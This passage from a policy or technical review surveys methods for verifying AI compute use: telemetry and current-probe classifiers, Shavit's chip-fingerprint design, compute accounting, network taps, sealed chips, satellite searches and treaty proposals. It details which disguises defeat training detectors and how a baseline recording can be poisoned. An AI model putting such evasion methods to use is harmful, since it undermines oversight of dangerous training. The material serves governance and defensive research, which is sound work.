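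When a customer has enough chips for a frontier training run, the provider has to look at how the customer uses them. Heim and colleagues expected such a run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with the chips exchanging data in regular patterns and sending little to the internet. Training and inference also draw power differently. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training holds thousands of chips near full power for days or months, although a site's draw can fall to 20–25% within seconds and recover just as fast. The power draw of inference rises and falls at random.

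Researchers had already trained programs called classifiers to recognise such patterns. One classifier, trained on records from a computing centre at MIT, was 95% accurate at telling AI jobs apart across ten types of model. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a provider had to report suspects to a regulator. They suggested that providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing. Providers would then use the classifier to check the declarations and investigate unclear cases.

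None of this work involved customers who were trying to hide what they were doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested that case on nine models of Nvidia chip in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they read nine counters built into every recent Nvidia chip, including those for power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 inference jobs would get about 3,000 false alarms.

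Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately disguising training and improving the classifier to detect it. They used 20 kinds of disguise, such as slowing the chip down or mixing training with inference. To test how well the classifier handled unfamiliar disguises, they tested it on each kind after training it only on the others. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but on the hardest disguises it was between 43% and 87%. The classifier has one lasting advantage because, in training, calculating how to adjust the model takes about twice as many operations as making the prediction, and a disguise cannot remove the energy those operations use.

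The main weakness is that software reads the counters. A cloud customer usually doesn't control that software, but the owner of a data centre does, and could replay old readings from harmless work while training something else. A cloud provider could therefore use the method now to check its customers, but an inspector checking the provider would need chips that protect the readings from tampering by the provider.

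### Measuring the current from outside

An inspector can check what a cluster is used for without relying on the owner's software by bringing a measuring instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

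Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, when the program changes the model's parameters. The chip spends that time waiting for memory, so its current dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to hide this, and their classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth combined LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, with long stretches of inference between updates. The classifier caught this 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once they added a rule to detect the dip. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

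*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which an inspector records the permitted work on the owner's own chip, then flags anything that looks different. The inspector doesn't need to know what hidden training looks like. Kimpson tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector found all 188 episodes of training inserted between periods of inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if this rate held, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips that raise them together.

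An owner would try to cheat during the first recording. If the owner secretly trains on the chip while the inspector is recording, the detector learns to accept training as normal. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of permitted work was enough to make the detector miss every sample in which training was disguised by sharing the chip with inference. The detector also raised no alarm that might have warned the inspector. Testing it with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of that training.

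Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. At a large site, an inspector would need one probe for each chip and would have to protect all the probes from tampering.

A single meter at the site's main power supply would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how such a meter might detect training. When many chips train one model, they repeat a cycle of computing and exchanging results about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with the same rhythm, and two readings a second are enough to detect it. The rhythm drifts, for example when a chip overheats, so the paper uses a method from sonar that follows a slowly changing tone.

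In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated it, by enormously varying the amount of work in each cycle. This hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a whole day. The disguise also made the model learn less from each operation. In small experiments, training an equally good model took 93–267% more compute, so a developer who hid a run this way would need roughly two to four times the chip time.

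These results are promising, but they come from a mathematical model of a data centre and nobody has yet repeated them at a real one. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that the meter detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it.

A slow meter also benefits the owner, because it reveals less. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and parameters of models, and even users' text. An owner could reasonably refuse a fast probe on every chip. A compromise may be possible, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of readings by a factor of 256.

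All of these tests check whether a chip is being used for training, a distinction that may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and inference could become more alike. The newer training methods that consist mostly of inference already resemble the LoRA disguise, the hardest one to detect, because they update the parameters only occasionally. Even a classifier that recognised training perfectly would not show whether the model is meant for folding proteins or breaking into computers.

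### Shavit's design

Shavit's 2023 proposal would tell an inspector much more. It combines records on the chip, records at the data centre and records of chip ownership:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage. It also calculates a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would be different if even one number were different. The firmware keeps the hash where the owner cannot change it.
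2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model processed them, and copies of the model from various stages. The inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
3. The inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of all AI chips. They visit the data centre, or have the servers brought to a neutral site, and check each chip's serial number, its stored fingerprints and any signs of tampering.
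4. For every fingerprint, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to it. Checking happens on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. Programs there repeat a few short stretches of the training and compare the results with the saved copies. They can also add up the compute, search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model. The inspectors learn only the outcome.
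5. Governments follow chips from the factory to their owners, so that the directory is complete and nobody can train on chips that inspectors don't know about.

The parameters make a good fingerprint because they depend on everything earlier in the run. To hide having trained a model to write malicious code, a developer would have to invent a record of harmless training that produces exactly the same parameters. Shavit thought this would plausibly be very hard, but nobody had proved it.

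A simpler trick would be to report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random parameters generated by a known formula, so that inspectors can recognise a new run. Developers could also register hashes of their data and settings before a run starts, which would commit them to an account of the run before they know which fingerprints the chips will record. Registering the data in advance is difficult if the model generates its own training data during the run, which has become more common since 2023.

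The design assumes that the most dangerous models will still need large training runs on specialised chips, and that those chips are secure enough that an owner cannot disable the logging without leaving visible damage. It also assumes a complete directory, although companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Finally, it assumes that rivals can agree on a cluster they both trust.

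Important parts of Shavit's proposal did not exist when he wrote it. One was a reliable way to check a training transcript. Researchers had developed a related method, proof of learning, that lets a company show it trained a model itself, but others had found ways to fool it. Shavit needs a stronger method, because a developer hiding a violation knows the true training history and might spend twice the cost of the run on covering it up. Another missing part was firmware that can find a model in the chip's memory, since different programs store it in different places.

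There was also no good way to prove that a chip was not being used for training. AI chips can run other work, such as climate simulations, which leaves no model to fingerprint. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips from logging until better methods became available. This is a serious gap, because a developer would do its forbidden training on the exempt chips. The 2026 measurements of electrical current and power could help close it, since they can at least indicate whether an exempt chip is being used for training.

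In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting faked code and data as an unsolved research problem, and they said that someone had to build the trusted cluster.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a share *f* of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, and that inspecting one of them always proves it. The formula for finding missing chips in a registry applies here too. Solved for the number of chips *n* that inspectors need in order to detect the run with probability *c*, it reads

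*n* = ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

For *f* = 1% and *c* = 95%, this gives about 298 chips. If 10% of the chips took part, 29 are enough.

In practice, some inspections are inconclusive. Shavit assumes that each chip stores a fingerprint at random times, once every ten days on average. Over 30 days, about 5% of the chips in a run would store none. That reduces the share of chips that could reveal the run from 1% to 0.95%, so inspectors would need about 314 chips instead of 298. If half of all inspections were inconclusive, for instance because the transcript check often gave no clear answer, they would need about 600.

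The share depends on the size of the run, so small runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would catch a forbidden run with 90% probability if the owner has 100,000 H100s:

| Size of the run | Inspections per year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (PaLM, a Google model) | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 |

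These numbers apply to a run that reaches twice the permitted size. A fingerprint recorded before the run passes the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. The run therefore has to continue long enough past the limit for a chip to record evidence. A government that wants to catch runs at 10²⁶ operations should set the limit for inspectors at half that.

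A developer trying to hide a training run gains little by training slowly. It would use fewer chips at once, but inspectors would have more months to find one of them. Spreading the run over many owners works better, since each would contribute only a small share. Inspectors would then have to treat all the chips in the world as one pool. For a pool of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the pool is growing, and Colossus 2 alone would make up about 5% of the stock that Shavit assumed.

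### Accounting for chip time

Other designs avoid some of the problems with fingerprints, or could work alongside them. They differ in what they can prove and in how much they show the inspector:

| Design | What it could prove | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Undeclared work was too small to be a large training run | Chip numbers, hours and a list of jobs |
| Re-running samples | A declared job was what the owner said it was | Ideally, only whether the results match |
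| Bandwidth limits | The chips cannot efficiently train a large model together | How the owner has wired the data centre |
| Traffic recorders | The owner has declared what entered and left the site | Hashes of the traffic |
| Secure enclosures | Whatever the software inside can check | Signed statements about the chips' work |

Compute accounting relies on the limit to how much work a cluster can do in a month. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it, the owner keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check it, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

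For example, 10,000 H100s provide 900,000 chip-days in 90 days. If inspectors have confirmed jobs that used 850,000 of these, 50,000 are unaccounted for. Even at peak speed, the chips could have performed only 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations in those 50,000 chip-days, less than half of the EU's threshold. The inspectors can therefore rule out a larger hidden run without knowing how those chip-days were used.

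Heim and colleagues considered simple versions of this feasible in 2024, because cloud providers can use a customer's bill to calculate the most computation the customer could have done. They can get a better estimate from the chips' counters, the flow of data or the power draw. A customer could still train part of a model with one provider and then move to another, so that neither sees a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer computes as well as how much. Someone who rents 50,000 chips for two weeks is working at the rate of a frontier developer, even if the two-week total is small.

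Checking is much harder when the owner lies about the jobs. Suppose the owner reports that a legitimate training run used its chips at 20% of their peak speed, when it really reached 40%. The run would have needed only half the reported time, leaving the chips free for something else during the other half. To notice this, an inspector has to know how fast the job could have run and how much power it should have used. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. An honest data centre that runs its jobs inefficiently would also look suspicious.

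### Re-running a sample of the work

An accounting system is reliable only if inspectors can check the declared jobs. The most direct check is to repeat part of a job and compare the results. If an owner claims that a million chip-hours went into answering customers' questions, inspectors could pick some of the questions at random, run the declared model on them, and see whether it gives the recorded answers. For training, they would start from one saved copy of the model, train it on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy.

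The cost depends on the size of the sample. Shavit argues that developers would accept an extra 1% on their computing costs far more easily than an extra 20%, and suggests looking for cheaper tests that trigger a full re-run only when something seems wrong.

Inspectors who repeat a training run will not get exactly the same results, because small hardware effects make even honest repetitions drift apart. They have to accept some difference, and a dishonest developer can try to stay within it. If inspectors accept too little difference, they will accuse honest developers of cheating.

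Whether this check is ready to use depends mostly on finding machines that both the owner and the inspector trust. The owner has to load its model and data, which may be worth billions of dollars, onto these machines, so it must be sure that nothing can leak out. The inspector must be sure that the owner has not rigged them to report a match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such infrastructure "a tall order". It would be easier for a regulator and a company in the same country, because the company could sue the regulator if its secrets leaked, whereas two rival states have no court that both would obey.

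### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Inspectors don't need to examine the work if the chips cannot do what the rule forbids. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips have to exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. Inference needs much less communication between groups of chips, because each group can hold a copy of the model and answer its own users.

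*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links within each pod and slow links out of it. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16 bits per gradient, one full exchange of gradients is 200 gigabytes. This would take about 27 minutes over a link of one gigabit per second, while a normal training cycle takes about a second. The same link could still carry more than 600,000 tokens of text a second, assuming 200 bytes per token. A single pod of H100s would take about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is too slow for a frontier training run.

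*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a more flexible version, in which the hardware would put an adjustable cap on the number of chips that can connect, or on the total bandwidth between them, instead of using fixed pods. An owner could then get permission for a larger run without rebuilding the data centre, but someone trying to cheat could tamper with the cap.

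This design is one of the closest to being ready for use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it probably needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to enter the building to check the cables and would have to keep monitoring them, but they wouldn't need access to the owner's code.

One disadvantage is that the limits would stop legal training runs as well as illegal ones, so they suit only clusters whose owners say they do only inference. The limits would not stop anyone from modifying a smaller model within one pod, and training methods that need less communication would weaken them. If pods were too small, the largest models would run slowly or not at all, so owners would press for bigger pods as models grow.

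### Recording what enters and leaves

Besides power sensors, Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for such a tap on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes everything that goes in or out. The inspector gets the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspector can choose some of the hashes and ask for the data behind them. The owner takes that data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and that the declared work produces those outputs from those inputs. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

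The owner might try to hide a message in the traffic, for example in the exact timing of each data packet or in header fields that normally contain random numbers. The device prevents this by sending packets on at times it sets itself and replacing the random numbers with new ones that the owner and the inspector generate together, so that neither can choose them.

The owner, in turn, worries that the device might send the owner's secrets to the inspector. The cable to the inspector therefore passes through an optical splitter, a simple piece of glass that gives the owner a copy of the light. The owner can check this copy to confirm that only the correct hashes are leaving. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built, which is an advantage because nobody has a reliable way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden functions.

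The device is meant to stop the data centre's owner from getting the results of a secret training run out unnoticed, but it would not prevent the run itself. A trained model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up two terabytes, which would be hard to explain as ordinary customer traffic. An employee could still carry it out on a few small drives, so the design also requires guards or cameras at the building. The device does not restrict what users type into a model, so an owner could still smuggle instructions in.

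Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Running the device could be a bigger burden, because the owner would have to store all the recorded traffic for as long as the rules require.

### Sealing the chips in

Many recent AI chips, including the H100, have a secure enclave, which most AI chips lacked in 2020. It lets a user prove which program ran without revealing it. In principle, a developer could use it to show that a model had passed a safety test, or that it had not trained on certain data. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies had not yet fully tested such uses. As with location checks, the main doubt is whether the enclaves would withstand an attack by a government's own laboratory.

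*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip and its memory in a protective case with a second processor, called the "guarantee processor". This processor would authenticate data from the chip and sign statements about the chip's work. If someone tried to open the case, the guarantee processor would erase its secret keys so that it could no longer sign anything. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses.

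This could provide the detailed evidence that Shavit wanted without relying on the security of the AI chip itself. Depending on the software, the inspector might learn only that a run stayed below a threshold, or might learn whether the chip's memory matches the job that the owner declared.

The case could surround a single chip, a circuit board or a whole rack, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). A larger case means fewer seals to check, but technicians would have to break the seal more often to make repairs. Sealed hardware exists in other industries, but a case for AI chips also has to let out a lot of heat.

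A cheaper alternative is a seal that does nothing when broken but shows the damage afterwards. That is enough if inspectors visit regularly and can wait until their next visit to discover a violation. An attacker might be able to open and repair a few such seals without leaving a trace. But a frontier training run would need a large share of a data centre's chips, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers it difficult to tamper with that many undetected.

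Progress seems to have been slower than it could have been. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said the wider project was still at an early design stage.

Sealed cases also raise a bigger problem of control than the other designs, because whoever writes the guarantee processor's software could make it refuse certain work or disable the chip, while a power meter can only take measurements. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action, so that no single government could switch off another country's data centres.

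## Finding undeclared clusters and verifying agreements between states

Power meters, network taps and sealed chips can only check a data centre that inspectors know about. An agreement between states therefore also needs a way to find clusters that nobody has declared. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten verification methods and sort them by whose cooperation they need:

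- National technical means need little or no help from the suspected state. They include satellite and aerial images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers.
- Access-dependent methods need the state's permission, because inspectors visit its data centres, chip factories or AI companies.
- Hardware-dependent methods need the agreement of the countries that make chips. The chips then report where they are, or warn that someone is using them in a forbidden way.

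Inspections and chip reports work best for sites and chips already on record, so the search for a secret cluster usually has to start with national technical means. Wasil and colleagues want a warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. They do not say how small a cluster each method could detect, but later papers do.

### Searching from outside

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller. The table combines its findings with a power estimate from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The costs assume about $31,000 per chip, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s cost $500,000 in 2025.

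| H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of chips | What a satellite picture shows | Who else uses as much electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | $3 billion | Large buildings, a substation, transmission lines | Large industrial plants |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | $300 million | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | Many factories, hospitals and campuses |
| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | $30 million | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Probably thousands of other data centres |
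| 100 | 0.1 MW | $3 million | A container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of businesses |

Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but must remove 10 megawatts of heat, normally through cooling towers. Towers are unusual beside such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A cluster a tenth the size can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel.

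Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. They warn that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Infrared images can show heat from a building whose purpose is otherwise unclear. The satellite company SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that its thermal images have a resolution of 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a building of 2,000 square metres would cover about 160 pixels, enough to see that it is hot, while a 12-metre container would cover only three or four. An owner could also try to hide the heat by putting the cluster underground or pumping the heat into a lake.

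The 10-megawatt limit will also correspond to more computing power as chips improve. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, computing performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a building that could hold 10,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 100,000 five years later while giving off the same amount of heat.

Electricity use gives a rough estimate of a site's computing capacity, and data centres draw a fairly steady load day and night. A foreign government could steal grid records or, with permission, install its own meters. Scher and colleagues add that the transmission lines to a very large site are visible in satellite images, and that burying them would be slow and also visible. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

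They consider power monitoring very useful to a foreign government for finding sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic, because a steady 10-megawatt load could belong to a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. Electricity records therefore produce a long list of suspected sites, which is useful only if inspectors can visit the sites or check them in some other way.

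A state could also avoid the public grid. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for more than 100,000 H100s. Few states have such reactors, and a state that used one would have to hide the reactor as well as the cluster. Wasil and colleagues describe energy monitoring as plausible in theory but unproven in practice.

Customs and bank records reveal purchases, so the price of a cluster's chips matters more for detection than the size of its building. If a region imports far more chips than its declared data centres need, an overseer has a reason to ask where the rest went. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme already checks buyers of American military equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Banks could similarly flag large purchases of AI hardware. A bank's suspicious activity report once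 helped uncover an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million.

Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain records as very useful to a country's own authorities for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but unreliable for clusters of 100 or fewer. A buyer can split a purchase among shell companies, and customs records will not help if a state makes its own chips or uses old ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. This tenfold range shows how little outsiders know about smuggled chips.

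Sales records limit how large a secret cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million probably belongs to identifiable owners too, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten secret sites with 100,000 chips each.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that hiding 100,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, would be difficult. Searching from outside therefore makes a secret frontier project risky to attempt, but cannot prove that none exists.

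### What Epoch AI's map reveals

Epoch AI's public database shows how much a research organisation can find without spies or legal powers. At its launch in late 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, its coverage had reached 44%.

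Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier research, then use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. One model uses the number and diameter of the cooling fans and the size of the cooling units.

TechSpot reports that these cooling estimates can vary by up to a factor of two, depending on fan speed. An inspector could not use such imprecise estimates to accuse a state of exceeding a limit by 30%, but would still know that an undeclared data centre existed, which matters more for a secret site.

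The user of a cluster is harder to identify. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 megawatts for computing equipment and a cost of $9 billion. It names Google as the owner of the chips but lists Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that contracts to rent compute are sometimes secret.

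The method is also hard for others to repeat exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its methodology but has not explained in detail how to analyse the images.

This is an easy test of detection because most of these companies are not trying to hide. They apply for permits, negotiate with electricity suppliers and tell investors about their plans. A government building a secret cluster would publish none of this. But the 44% is only what Epoch AI has documented so far, and that share almost tripled in less than a year. An intelligence agency with better satellites, informants and intercepted messages should find more, but nobody outside such an agency can say how much more.

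### What nuclear inspectors count

Mauricio Baker, who later led the study of six ways to verify AI agreements, looked for lessons in nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes three kinds of treaty, under which inspectors count different things:

- Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, measures the material, checks the layout of buildings and keeps them under surveillance.
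- Under treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, the two countries counted each other's ready-to-use weapons. At first they relied on satellites, and later they also allowed inspections.
- For bans on nuclear tests, about 300 sensor stations listen for explosions and sample the air for particles.

An AI agreement would probably resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty most closely, because chips, like nuclear material, have many legitimate uses. The number of sites to monitor would also be manageable. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and a 2023 study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

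The strongest verification system for each kind of treaty has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. This is encouraging, although the record would not include a perfectly hidden violation. Weaker systems have failed. The IAEA's earlier inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite them. In response, governments strengthened the system and made it easier to inspect suspicious sites.

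Designers of AI agreements could make the same mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to search more widely. Suppliers of specialised equipment could reveal where they have delivered it, and inspectors could visit suspicious buildings. Inspectors could also compare data centres with their plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.

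Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying hardware-based AI treaties would be no worse than problems that states have already managed. For instance, a government might not want to reveal where its data centres are, but nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

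Preparing to verify an agreement takes years. Engineers have to develop chip inspection methods that protect secrets, resist tampering and do not cost too much, and states need laws and precedents for inspections. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The two superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system that states could expand quickly if they became more worried about AI.

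The comparison has limits. An inspector can measure whether uranium is suitable for a reactor or a weapon, but a chip looks the same whether or not it has been used in a forbidden training run. Governments have also long treated nuclear weapons as an urgent danger, and Baker acknowledges that they are probably less willing to accept expensive verification for AI, at least until they consider its risks more pressing.

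### MIRI's 16-chip limit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would go far beyond nuclear-style accounting of the largest sites. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip rules are meant to make these limits enforceable.

Each country would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and the country would update it every 90 days. The country would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until the agreement's technical body certified that they had been destroyed.

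All registered clusters would have to be in monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters would often have to move, and their owners would use them remotely. Even a university laboratory with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be above the limit.

The limit of 16 works by making large training runs impossibly slow. Sixteen H100s running at half of their peak speed perform

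16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the Californian threshold, would take 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,980 years. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would halve that to about 990 years, which is still impractical.

The draft's own ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is much easier to reach. Sixteen chips would take about four years, or two years at 8-bit precision. They could perform 10²² operations in one or two weeks without anyone's approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

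Finding all these clusters would be the hard part. The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect has more than 600 times as many chips as one with 16, so each country's own authorities would have to do most of the searching. They could require owners to report clusters, search sales records, pay people to hand over chips, and pose as buyers on the black market.

Under the schedule in the appendix, authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. The smallest registered clusters could take two years. This conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. A government that missed this deadline would be in violation even if it was doing its best.

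Domestic authorities can be relied on to find chips that a company hides from its government, but not chips that the government itself hides from rival states. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in 12 days. A foreign government would probably not find a cluster of that size in satellite images, and might learn about it only from an informant or an inspection.

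A higher ceiling on training runs would be easier to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they compared set a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, which leaves plenty of time to detect it. But a higher ceiling permits more powerful models. Negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty faced the same problem, and they left out underground nuclear tests because those were hard to detect.

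Monitored chips could also be dangerous if a government expelled the inspectors. Running at half of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 116 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a site as large as Colossus 2 would take about eight days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would give other countries much more time to react, perhaps a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI models.

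Proposed agreements between states rely on the threat of punishment to deter a government from breaking out. Other members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or airstrikes. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so a country might not follow such a rule.

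The draft's decision-making rules are another weakness. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, approves inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious but would not reveal what was in the building, though the other country could still use satellites and spies.

### Narrower agreements and mutual warning

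States could start with agreements that ask less of them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assess how well states could verify several kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort:

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
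| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies involving AI computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing is politically difficult because the recipient might misuse what it receives. Pooling is easier because members of a joint institution can normally see what it does with their contributions.

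These ratings seem to contradict Scher and colleagues, who think their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today. The difference is partly about how much intrusion states will accept. Harack and colleagues look for rules that could apply even to secret military and intelligence computing without exposing it. They also assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips and would switch off any chips the inspectors cannot verify. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming that it is doing permitted work, but few armed forces would agree to switch off their computers to avoid an inspection.

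States could also agree to notify each other about their AI work without prohibiting any of it. Scher and colleagues include such measures in a possible path towards their full agreement. The United States and China would set up secure channels between senior officials. Each year, they would confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, including their purpose, hardware and data centre locations. They would also give advance notice of training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds.

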